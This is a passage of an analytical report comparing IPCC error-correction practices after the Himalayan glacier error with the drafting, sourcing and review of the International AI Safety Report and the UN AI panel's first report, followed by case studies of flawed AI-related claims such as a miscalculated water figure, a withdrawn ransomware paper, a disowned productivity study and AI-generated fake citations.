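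The freshwater chapter has a box on Himalayan glaciers with projections from 14 climate models. By 2035, the results range from a 2 percent gain in ice to a 29 percent loss. By 2100, the average loss is 45 percent with moderate greenhouse gas emissions and 68 percent with high emissions, rated as medium confidence. The box also rates it "virtually certain" (more than 99 percent likely) that these projections are more reliable than the earlier claim about 2035.

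The glaciologist Regine Hock and the economist Golam Rasul led the chapter on high mountains in the 2019 special report on the ocean and frozen regions. The report projects that the world's glaciers will lose between 18 and 36 percent of their mass from 2015 to 2100, depending on emissions. It lists regions with mostly small glaciers that could lose more than 80 percent, such as central Europe and the tropical Andes, but does not include the Himalayas. Working Group I's 2021 volume, whose lead authors included the glaciologist Guðfinna Aðalgeirsdóttir, concluded that mountain glaciers will keep melting for decades or centuries.

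Later research still points to severe ice loss. In 2023 the mountain research centre ICIMOD reported that glaciers in the Hindu Kush Himalaya had lost ice 65 percent faster in the 2010s than in the decade before. It projected that they could lose up to 80 percent of their volume by 2100 if emissions remain high. In *Glacier preservation doubled by limiting warming to 1.5°C versus 2.7°C*, Zekollari, Schuster and colleagues (2025) estimated that 2°C of warming would eventually leave only about a quarter of the region's 2020 ice, though the glaciers would take centuries to adjust fully to the new temperature.

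The IPCC's later reports, which had specialists among their authors, got Himalayan glaciers right. They are a poor test of the reforms, because after 2010 anyone writing about those glaciers for the IPCC would have known about the 2035 claim and checked every date. A fair test would examine obscure passages on subjects that had never caused a scandal.

Nobody seems to have compared error rates in IPCC chapters before and after 2011, or counted how often Working Group I's authors have cross-checked Working Group II's drafts. Researchers could at least attempt the count, because the comments are now online.

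### Corrections since 2011

The corrections are also hard to count. The IPCC's *Errata* page links to a list of corrections for every working group volume of the fifth and sixth assessments, but it gives no total and doesn't separate errors that outsiders reported from those that authors found. Even a total would be ambiguous, since a longer list could mean that authors made more mistakes or that the IPCC had become better at admitting them.

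Many of the known corrections are small. *UN panel issues corrections for climate report* (2013) describes six changes to the summary of Working Group I's volume, made after the authors found mistakes in the version governments had approved. The IPCC's log of edits to the 2014 Working Group II volume lists the deletion of a reference that the final text no longer cited.

One correction did concern Himalayan glaciers. A table in the summary of the 2014 Working Group II volume attributed "increased flow in four rivers" to shrinking glaciers in the Himalayas and Central Asia. The final version has "several rivers" and names no mountains (IPCC, 2018). This vaguer wording came after governments had approved the summary line by line.

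The IPCC has corrected reports years after publishing them. It was still correcting Working Group II's 2007 volume in April 2013 and Working Group III's 2014 volume in March 2021.

### A specialist's error in the 2014 volume

The best-known mistake in the 2014 volume involved an expert in the field, the economist Richard Tol. He was a coordinating lead author of Chapter 10, on economic sectors, and had published a widely used comparison of estimates of how global warming would affect human welfare.

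Tol had dropped the minus signs from two estimates in that 2009 paper, which turned losses into gains. *Richard Tol's Gremlins Continue to Undermine His Work* (2015), on the campaigning website DeSmog, quotes the journal's correction, in which Tol blamed "gremlins". The original curve showed net benefits from warming of less than about 2°C. In the corrected curve, the expected effects are "always negative". The LSE (London School of Economics) reported a similar correction to a 2013 paper, in which Tol had cited another economist's estimate for 2.5°C of warming as a gain of 0.9 percent of GDP instead of a loss of 0.9 percent.

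Bob Ward, who works on climate policy at the LSE, noticed errors in the IPCC chapter's table and figure. In emails to the chapter's two coordinating lead authors (Arent and Ward, 2014), he apologised for writing so late. The faulty text had entered the chapter after the second review, and Ward had only just found a leaked copy of the final draft on a blog. In a later account for the LSE, he wrote that only one of the 20 estimates showed a significant net benefit, yet the chapter stated that the estimates "disagree on the sign".

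Doug Arent, the other coordinating lead author, replied that the chapter had been adjusted as appropriate. Ward says Tol did not answer him and instead posted a corrected graph on his blog with disparaging comments. Ward is not a neutral source on the dispute, but the journals' corrections confirm that the signs were wrong. In another LSE document, Ward also argued that Tol had confused two figures in a paper by the economist William Nordhaus.

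Unlike the Asia team, Tol knew enough to judge his source, but he had compiled the table himself and so had less reason to look up the original papers again. Putting a specialist on every team would not prevent this kind of mistake. A reference check by an outsider would have been a better safeguard, because anyone who compared the table with the papers could have found a missing minus sign.

Such a check would also have to come late enough to catch text added after the last expert review. The WWF reference and the claim about African crop yields entered the 2007 volume after that review, and the faulty text in Chapter 10 of the next assessment also came in after its last expert review. The reforms did not fix this problem. Governments comment on the revised summary before they approve it, but no rule requires new chapter text to go back to expert reviewers.

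### Rules for the seventh assessment

Governments are supposed to review the IPCC's principles at least every five years, but they postponed the review due in 2020 because of the pandemic. The IPCC (2026) circulated a list of unresolved problems before a meeting in Bangkok in March 2026. The seventh assessment was already under way without an agreed timetable. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that many governments wanted the three main volumes ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read the drafts.

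The IPCC's elected officers disagreed about who chooses the authors. The procedures give the task to the officers of each working group, but the full Bureau's terms of reference seem to give it to the Bureau as a whole. One member, Malak Nory, saw no contradiction and argued that the working group officers select authors and the full Bureau reviews the selection. Others suggested new criteria, including age, career stage and balance within regions. Cromwell Lukorito raised the tension between regional representation and expertise, which had also affected the 2007 Asia team, and thought more detailed criteria could ease it.

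The proposal closest to the glacier problem came from Şiir Kılkış, who wanted review editors to look for expert reviewers so that a chapter's reviewers cover every field it needs. Kılkış also wanted rules for review editors who come from the same institution or country as the authors they oversee.

Some chapters now have "chapter scientists" who assist the authors, much like the assistants the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency asked for in 2010. But the IPCC's chair pointed out that chapter scientists have no standing in the procedures, and the officers discussed them mainly as a way to train young researchers and correct regional imbalances. Unless the IPCC assigns them to check sources, they may not do the work the Dutch agency intended.

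The literature rules of 2011 still apply. The officers asked governments for guidance on how authors should use indigenous and local knowledge, much of which is not published in journals. Edvin Aldrian raised a more basic concern, that quality control has gaps and chapters apply the uncertainty guidance inconsistently. The officers did not forward this to governments because it fell outside the topics they had grouped for discussion. This is one member's view, but it suggests that two of the main reforms have not been fully put into practice.

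Germany complained that the IPCC publishes corrections differently from one report to another. The chair objected to the error protocol because only typographical errors qualify for its quick route, so even a wrongly described line on a graph has to go through the longer procedure. The officers included neither point among their priorities for the Bangkok meeting.

At a meeting on assessment methods in February 2026, participants strongly agreed that the IPCC needs a standing body to write and update guidance on artificial intelligence (AI). They found it easier to agree on general UN principles than on what authors may do. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz wanted the IPCC to approve each use of AI in advance, while the chair advised waiting for the meeting's report. The IPCC therefore had no operational rules, when governments gathered in Bangkok, on whether authors could use AI to find sources, summarise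 them or check a draft against them.

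## 2023 to 2026: how international AI risk reports are written, sourced and checked

Governments can now consult two international assessment reports on AI risk. The UK government commissioned the older one and said in 2024 that IPCC practice had helped inspire the report's guiding principles. Many of the two reports' authors are AI researchers, but the reports also cover weapons, employment and child development. Their authors therefore have to assess claims outside their expertise, much as the IPCC's Asia chapter authors did.

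The older series, the International AI Safety Report, began with a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the most advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) then published shorter updates, the second that November. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026.

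The other report is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's first report |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 33 writers under a chair | 40 panel members, with UN support staff |
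| Sources | Any "high-quality" source, with a mark on industry work | No rule stated, no marks |
| Outside review | Specialists, government nominees, companies, civil society | None described |
| Publication of comments and replies | Not required | None mentioned |
| Last word | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Procedure for reported errors | None | None stated |

### Who decides what goes in

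The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the AI Safety Report. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the scope and wording. He is supposed to choose people from a range of backgrounds, but, as at the IPCC, no rule requires a specialist for each subject.

Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who see a near-final draft. If the nominees and the chair can't agree on a passage, the chair decides, but the nominees can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. This right would have been useful to India in 2006, when it asked for a source for the Himalayan figures. Only the government nominees have it, so a virologist who reviews a draft and thinks a sentence is wrong has to persuade the writers or find a nominee willing to object.

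Britain wrote these procedures for the first report and was supposed to review them before any more reports came out. The notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still directed readers to the original document. Bengio and colleagues describe a slightly different arrangement for the 2026 edition: the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and the chair had ultimate responsibility. The practice may not have changed, but a reviewer in a dispute would want to know who would settle it.

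No single person decides what goes into the UN panel's report. It represents the members' "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, according to its disclaimer (which presumably means "unanimous" by "unilateral"), and no member has to endorse every point. Most members are computer scientists, but the panel also includes a journalist, Maria Ressa, who co-chairs it with Bengio, a philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, and a specialist on children and digital media, Sonia Livingstone. The list of members gives their countries but not their fields, and nobody signs individual sections. Readers therefore can't tell whether the members who know a subject agreed with what the panel wrote about it.

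The two groups also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran sit on the UN panel and advised on the 2026 AI Safety Report. The UN panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the claim that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Baethge and Jergas would call this a secondary quotation. When the two reports agree, their agreement should not count as two independent confirmations.

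### Review without a public record

Bengio and colleagues describe a two-stage review. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the sections. A combined draft then goes to the government nominees, senior advisers, civil society organisations, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The first stage improves on the review of the Asia chapter because someone seeks out reviewers who know the subject. IPCC reviewers chose what to comment on, and no glaciologist chose the page on glaciers. The AI Safety Report names about 70 informal reviewers, including the labour economist David Autor and several people who test what AI models know about biology, but it doesn't list the sections they read.

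It is harder to find out what happened to the reviewers' comments. The writers and the chair "consider feedback" and use it "where appropriate". There is no equivalent of the IPCC's review editors, so nobody outside the writing team is responsible for checking the replies. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the comments. If a reviewer pointed out a contradiction as plain as the one David Saltz found, and the writers missed it, outsiders would probably never find out.

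The web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content, and the next sentence expresses thanks to industry leaders for "valuable input". Presumably this means no company or government had a veto. Readers could judge for themselves if they could see what the companies had asked for. The government nominees have a mixed role too, since they advise the chair on the content and also promote the findings in their own countries, according to the membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*.

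The UN panel had far less time. Its members first met in March 2026 and finished about three months later, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They describe their report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that this consultation had not yet happened. But Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, called the realities the report describes "independently verified" in the UN's announcement.

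The reference list shows signs of the rush. One study of AI toys appears three times under different numbers. Two entries for different papers by different authors give the same web link, so at least one of the links must be wrong. A sentence about gains from AI tools in schools cites a 2017 article on One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops. The panel had drafting staff, and a research assistant could have found all of these errors in a few days without expert knowledge.

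Neither report has an error-handling procedure like the one the IPCC adopted in 2011. The AI Safety Report gives an email address for enquiries, which readers could use to report a mistake, but nobody has to log the message, consult an outside expert or reply by a deadline. The update log on the British government's page for the January 2025 edition records only the addition of translations. The report later moved to its own website, so the log isn't evidence that nobody found a mistake.

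New editions partly make up for this. The AI Safety Report has come out about once a year, with updates in between, so an error might not stand for as long as the 2035 claim did. But a new edition can drop a false statement without anyone telling the people who relied on the old one. Each risk section in the 2026 edition has a part headed "Updates". In the sections on biology, cyberattacks and jobs, these parts cover new evidence and mention no corrections.

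### Who could have written the biology section

The central question in the 2026 edition's section on biological and chemical weapons is whether AI makes it easier for people to produce them. Answering it takes knowledge of both laboratory work and AI, so it is a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense, like the question of when the glaciers will disappear.

The section has no named authors. One way to judge the team's competence is to check which of the 33 writers also co-wrote works the section cites. Five of them did. Nicole Wheeler, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, co-wrote four of the works, three of them about screening orders for synthetic DNA. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, co-wrote two on AI and biological misuse. Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani are AI researchers who co-wrote a conference paper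 that the section cites for doubts about how much the evidence shows.

The AI report's team had at least two people who work on the subject and three others who had published doubts about the evidence, whereas the Asia chapter's team had nobody comparable for glaciers. The government nominees included a geneticist, Aoife McLysaght, and a biochemist, Canada's chief science adviser Mona Nemer, though nobody had asked the countries that nominated them for biologists.

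This crude comparison misses any writer who knows biology but whose work the section doesn't cite, and it can miss cited writers because the reference list shortens long lists of authors. More importantly, it can't show that Wheeler or Moulange wrote the section or even read it. The IPCC prints the authors' names on each chapter, so outsiders could establish that the Asia team had no glaciologist.

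### Counting the section's references

The section introduces 74 new references. The table sorts them by where they appeared, according to the reference list. The asterisks come from the report and mark work that an AI company published or that has a majority of authors from AI companies.

| Type of source | Number | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 27 | 0 |
| Preprints (papers posted before peer review) | 19 | 4 |
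| AI companies' own documents | 9 | 9 |
| Think tanks and research institutes | 8 | 0 |
| Governments and the World Health Organization | 3 | 0 |
| News items in Nature | 3 | 0 |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | 2 | 0 |
| Conference paper, book and academy commentary | 3 | 0 |

Journal articles make up 36 percent of the section's references, which is not unusual by the standard of Working Group III's 2001 volume, where Bjurström and Polk found the same share. The section cites no newspapers or magazines apart from Nature's news pages. It also doesn't rely on a campaign group's report in the way the IPCC's 2007 assessment relied on WWF's for its claim about Himalayan glaciers.

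The count has several weaknesses. It leaves out seven sources, five of them with an asterisk, that the writers had cited in earlier sections and used again here. One of the 27 journal articles is a one-page editorial in Science rather than reviewed research. Some of the preprints had since passed peer review, including those on the biological models Evo and ESM3, which Science had published by early 2025. The count also gives a source that supports a passing remark the same weight as one that supports the main finding.

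That last weakness matters most here. Five of the 27 journal articles support a single sentence about the benefits of AI for medicine and research. Three more are about general precautions such as cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs. The findings that a minister would remember come from sources other than journal articles. The statement that an OpenAI model beat 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures comes from a preprint. What evidence the section has that AI helps people more than the internet does with tasks resembling weapons work comes mainly from a study that Anthropic reported in a document about its own model. A graph of AI systems approaching or passing expert scores draws on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The claim that 23 percent of the best biological AI tools have high potential for misuse comes from a think tank's report, and the claim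 that only 3 percent of 375 such tools have any safeguards comes from a blog post by the research institute Epoch AI.

No journal reviewed any of these five findings, although readers might assume otherwise from the section's reference list. The sources may still all be correct.

### Reviewers who wrote the sources

Some of the people best able to check these findings had also produced them. Jasper Götting, Dan Hendrycks and Seth Donoughe, three of the virology preprint's nine authors, are among the AI Safety Report's informal reviewers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience employed one of the writers, reviewed the draft and published three of the section's sources, including the sources for two of its three figures. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed a draft containing a box about their safety assessments, and the box relies on the companies' own documents.

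People in this position are good at catching misquotation but less likely to object that the study itself was weak. Götting would have noticed if the writers had misquoted the 94 percent figure, whereas nobody asked Vladimir Kotlyakov to check how his estimate was quoted. Nigel Arnell, though, whose water study the IPCC misused in 2007, at first thought the faulty sum was appropriate. Few people know both virology and AI models, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but that makes it more useful to have a reader from just outside the group, such as a laboratory virologist with no stake in the tests.

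The asterisks help readers find the company sources. The IPCC dropped its own labels in 2011 because it feared the work and misjudgements that labelling would involve. The AI Safety Report has more than 1,400 references, and its staff still labelled them, though by a different test. An asterisk shows who produced a source, but not whether anyone reviewed it.

The IPCC's worry about misjudgements was reasonable too. Articles on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations, have no asterisk, although most of their authors worked at Google DeepMind. The two Frontier Model Forum documents have none either, because the rule covers only for-profit companies and the forum is a consortium that such companies set up. Labels also don't help readers who skip them. The Anthropic study appears in the main text only as "a recently published real-world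 uplift study", with an asterisk on the reference number.

The UN panel has no such system. Its references mix journal articles with news stories, company announcements and a McKinsey web page. The panel states as fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, citing a Reuters story whose headline attributes the record to an analyst's note.

### Why a ban on grey literature would empty the report

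After 2010, many people thought the IPCC should exclude some or all unreviewed sources. Doing the same in AI reports would be much more harmful. Because the field moves so fast, the British rules accept from the start that "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed", but they require writers to cite only high-quality sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence.

Under a ban, the biology section could still include the experiment in which researchers used a drug-design tool to design toxic molecules, because a journal published it. The section would lose the Anthropic study and the earlier studies by RAND and OpenAI that found little or no effect. A reader would learn that AI can be dangerous in a laboratory, but not whether a chatbot helps an attacker more than a search engine does.

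Age is only part of the reason. Anyone can measure a glacier, and Graham Cogley could check the IPCC's figure without permission, but AI companies decide who may test their models before release and what to publish about the results. The UN panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. In biology, a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous procedure might also help someone carry it out, so researchers test people on harmless substitutes, and some results stay secret or classified. Bengio and colleagues explain the biology difficulties in a separate box, and under "Evidence gaps" they warn that the tests could overstate or understate the risk.

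So consulting a specialist, which would have prevented the error in the Asia chapter, helps less here. A virologist who reads that a model gave substantial help can ask how many people took part and how closely the tasks resembled real ones, but may not be able to get answers. The IPCC's old rule, which required authors to send a copy of any unpublished source and the name of someone who could say more about it, would work well in this situation. Reviewers could then ask to see what a company had left out of its public document.

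### Copying the IPCC or working faster

The main argument for a slow review on the IPCC's model is that it builds trust. Several hundred people can comment on a chapter, including people its authors would never have thought to ask, such as Saltz. Governments find it hard to disown a summary they approved line by line. Outsiders can also use the public archive to work out what went wrong, as they did with the Asia chapter.

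The main argument against it is that the evidence would be out of date. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The IPCC's Asia chapter took about a year and a half to get from its first expert review to publication. At that pace, the tasks would have become 6 to 23 times as long over that period. A true statement about what AI can't do might well be false by the time delegates had agreed on the wording. The biology section treats studies from 2024 as already overtaken by better models.

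Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma" in which, if governments wait for firm evidence, it may come too late to act on.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their report in 2026. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because the UN panel would cover the broader subjects. Covering fewer subjects means fewer claims outside the writers' expertise, though weapons, cyberattacks and jobs still take them into three other fields. The UN panel, by contrast, covered everything from farming to child safety in under 60 pages. It wrote in one sentence that AI tools improve the monitoring of conflicts between people and wildlife by 65 percent, without saying where or compared with what. The figure may be sound, but like the IPCC's 2035 date for the glaciers, it is attractive because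 it is precise, and few of the panel's members work in the field it comes from.

The *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that an advisory council try to reach consensus on each report but be able to approve it, or amend its wording, by a two-thirds majority. This procedure is mainly meant to secure political support. It would be quicker than the IPCC's method but looks weaker as a check on facts. A council member who doubted a figure, as India did in 2006, would have to persuade two-thirds of the others, most of whom would know no more about the subject than the authors did.

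A report can be produced faster than the IPCC's without losing much protection against errors like the 2035 claim, because the slowest parts of the IPCC's process did little to stop it. The claim stayed in the chapter through two rounds of review, and line-by-line approval did not cover it. Naming each section's authors would take no extra time. Publishing the review comments and replies would not delay the report if the secretariat did it after the report came out, as the IPCC does. Nor would a procedure for handling errors, which starts only after publication.

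Publishing reviewers' comments on the biology section could reveal dangerous details, and the British rules already exempt confidential and classified material from openness. Company staff might also be less frank if they knew that competitors would read their remarks. Godlee et al. found that reviewers who had to sign their reports caught as many weaknesses as those who didn't, but the study's reviewers were doctors judging a stranger's paper, so the result may not apply to company staff. A secretariat could withhold the sensitive passages and publish the rest.

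Specialist review is the only safeguard that takes extra time, and it takes less when the text is short. The UN panel plans separate briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. A handful of outside specialists could review such a brief in a few weeks, if the panel recruits child psychologists and ecologists as well as people who study AI.

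## 2025 and 2026: unsupported claims in writing about AI, and which checks stop them

One glaciologist could have stopped the 2035 claim, and so could a reader who checked the arithmetic or compared two neighbouring sentences. Which of these checks would help an AI assessment report depends on the mistakes people make when they write about AI. Several came to light in 2025 and 2026, and the people involved left good records of how the mistakes got into print and who found them.

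### A data centre and a town's water

In *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population of about 88,000. She repeated the comparison in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington (Undark, 2025), read the book that autumn and doubted the number. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley (2025) divided the town's supposed annual consumption, listed in Hao's endnotes as 5,097,946 litres, by the number of residents and the days in a year. The result was about 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. He guessed correctly that the figure in the endnotes was in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

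Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December, about a month after Masley's post. She explained that a government document had given the wrong unit, and accepted that checking whether its numbers made sense would have prevented the error. With the right unit, the data centre could use 5.33 billion litres a year and the residents used 5.10 billion. The book now says the data centre could use more water than the whole town.

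Hao had suspected the unit before publication. In an exchange below Masley's post, she and Masley discussed how the figure had survived. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the water service whether it had confused litres with cubic metres, and got no answer. They then consulted journalists and organisations that had followed the story for years, who confirmed the number. These people had presumably seen the same document or heard the figure from one another, so their agreement added little evidence, as with the publications that repeated the 2035 date. Dividing the figure by the population would have settled the question.

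Masley also objected that Google's figure of 169 litres a second was the most it would be allowed to draw, and he pointed to a Google site in Oregon that used about a fifth of a similar allowance. Hao kept the maximum, because researchers have not agreed on how far to reduce it and her sentence says "could". One site in another country is weak evidence for a reduction, so her choice is defensible on this point.

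His criticism of a second number was better supported. Hao had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gives that range, 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, for water *withdrawn*, most of which power plants return to its source. The study's next sentence gives consumption as 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much. Hao later changed "consume" to "use". Anyone who opened the study could have caught this mistake, but opening the document about Cerrillos would only have confirmed the wrong unit.

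### The share of ransomware attacks attributed to AI

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors belonged to a cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for the company Safe Security.

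The claim is weaker later in the paper, which attributes 80.83 percent of 2,811 recorded attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". This figure counts every attack by a gang that the authors believed used AI, whether or not the gang used it in that attack.

A table in the paper lists ten gangs, whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Two of them, Play with 340 attacks and Medusa with 199, are missing from the paper's separate list of groups that use AI. The other eight made 2,272 attacks, which is 80.83 percent of 2,811. So the paper's percentage is the share of the ten gangs' attacks that came from these eight. If the table had listed a different ten gangs, the percentage would have been different, even if no criminal had changed how they worked.

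The paper also contradicts itself. The table's heading calls all ten gangs "AI associated", which would make the share 100 percent. The text gives 2,811 attacks for 2023 and 2024 together, but the table gives 5,562. The paper lists 155 attacks for the gang ALPHV and 189 for BlackBasta, then swaps the two numbers just below.

The statistic spread anyway. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan wrote in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that AI now powered 80 percent of ransomware attacks. That September, Sivesind (2025) repeated the figure to two decimal places in *When Ransomware Meets AI* and said it came from comprehensive, real-world data.

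Criticism from specialists led to the paper's removal. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major gang as using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He also noticed that Emotet, malware the paper used as an example, had disappeared years earlier. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. MIT Sloan removed the paper late in 2025, more than five months after its date, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

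Michael Siegel, one of the authors, promised a revised version. He told reporters that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more and that "we should find a way to measure it". Both may be true, but the second is odd because the paper's title already states a measurement.

### A study whose data MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a second-year PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described the effects of introducing an AI tool for finding new materials at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Researchers with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A widely shared AI productivity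 paper was retracted*, adds that the output of the top tenth of researchers supposedly rose by 81 percent. The post lists The Atlantic, the Wall Street Journal and Nature's news section among the outlets that reported the results.

Two MIT economists whom the student had thanked in a footnote, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, came to doubt the study and told the university. On 16 May 2025, a little under six months after the preprint appeared, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had begun a confidential review in early February, so for about three months people there had doubts that other readers could not have known about. Anyone who finished an assessment report that winter could have cited the study, marked as a preprint, without breaking any rule.

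Student privacy law prevented MIT from disclosing the outcome of the review, but MIT said it requested a withdrawal to "mitigate the effects of misconduct". Fraud therefore seems the most likely explanation, although MIT has not publicly said that anyone invented the data.

Checking the quoted figures against the paper would not have revealed a problem, because they were all in it, and a gain of 44 percent is large but quite possible. Readers needed the company's own data to verify the figures, but had to take the student's word for those. Governments that rely on AI companies' accounts of their own tests are in a similar position, although they know which company to ask.

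The repository that hosted the paper accepted withdrawal requests only from authors, and Toner-Rodgers had not made one when MIT published its statement. MIT asked the repository to withdraw the paper, and the repository later took it down. The Atlantic's January podcast episode about the study, *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), now has an editor's note explaining what happened.

### References that did not exist

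The other cases concern references rather than findings. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces the conditions attached to unemployment benefits. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleagues with work they had not done. On 22 August a journalist asked the department about the errors.

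The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released the journalist's message. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title to support a point about modular software design, but the article argues against imposing excessive conditions on people who receive benefits.

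Deloitte said in a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025) that, after finishing the analysis, its staff had given AI tools a list of sources and the draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in the right style. Staff had also used AI to shorten a court case summary. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The faulty citations entered the report at the very end, after most of the checking, as the WWF reference did in the Asia chapter.

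The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded that Deloitte return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte supplied a corrected report on 26 September and insisted that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), shows further corrections in February 2026.

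Deloitte's findings may be right, since much of its evidence was the system's code. But if several references can be removed from a report without changing its recommendations, those references did little to support them.

South Africa's government made the same mistake in a draft national policy on AI. Its Cabinet approved the draft for public comment in March 2026, and the Government Gazette published it on 10 April. An organisation called Article One wrote to the minister about problems with the draft on 24 April, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. The next day, the news site News24 reported that at least six of the 67 references were fictitious. Editors of the journals concerned had confirmed to its reporters that they had never published the articles.

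The department at first said that the bad references did not affect the policy's substance, African Insider reported. But on 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

A report by KPMG, another consulting firm, posed a harder problem because many of its sources were real. The report, published in October 2025, covered how companies use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, checked the report's 45 references in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Only five pointed accurately to a real source. GPTZero could match 33 references to a likely source, but judged that 14 of those sources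 did not support the claims they were cited for.

One source, a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway, was cited to show that the railway was using AI agents, but it does not mention AI. In another source, the agents are human employees of a Dutch telephone company. GPTZero has an interest in finding such errors, but it published its verdict on each reference, so sceptics can check them.

In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* that KPMG had withdrawn its AI report, which had been public for about eight months. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that the report described their AI systems incorrectly. KPMG could have asked any of the four to check the description of its own systems before publication.

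### Whose field it was

Siegel and his co-authors were writing about cybersecurity, which was their job, so hardly any of this is epistemic trespassing. Like Richard Tol's missing minus signs, their paper shows that having specialists on a team does not guarantee a sound number. Carelessness explains the contradictions between its tables. They also treated attacks by gangs that use AI as attacks driven by AI, which is harder to excuse because it produced the headline.

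Hao's situation was the most like that of the Asia authors. She is a journalist who had to judge a figure about municipal water, and she deferred to people who seemed to know. But she has a degree in mechanical engineering and had noticed that something was wrong, so she needed a quick calculation rather than expertise in water supply. Masley didn't work in that field either.

Toner-Rodgers was an economist writing about materials science, so his study addressed a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense. This may have made the study harder for any one reader to judge, because economists and materials scientists know little about each other's work, but it does not explain the unreliable data.

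AI generated the false references, and people failed to catch them. Deloitte admitted this, Malatsi thought it likely, and GPTZero inferred it in KPMG's case from the pattern of mistakes. A consultant who reviews software may well not know Australian welfare law, but can check whether a book exists without legal training.

The people who repeated these claims mostly deferred to sources they trusted, which Levy argues is how most people decide what to believe. A reporter who sees MIT's name on a paper has a reason to trust it. MIT's name was on both the ransomware paper and the materials study, but that didn't mean a journal had reviewed either one.

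### Five checks compared

The table applies five checks to the 2035 claim and to the AI cases. The costs are rough estimates for a chapter or report of ordinary difficulty.

| Check | 2035 claim | Water in Cerrillos | Ransomware | Materials study | False references | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the original source | In part | No | Yes | No | Yes | 15 minutes per reference, days if unpublished |
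| Test the order of magnitude | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | A few minutes per number |
| Look for contradictions in the text | Yes | A hint | Yes | None known | Rarely | An hour or two per chapter |
| Send the sentence to a specialist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Yes | Under an hour of their time, plus days of waiting |
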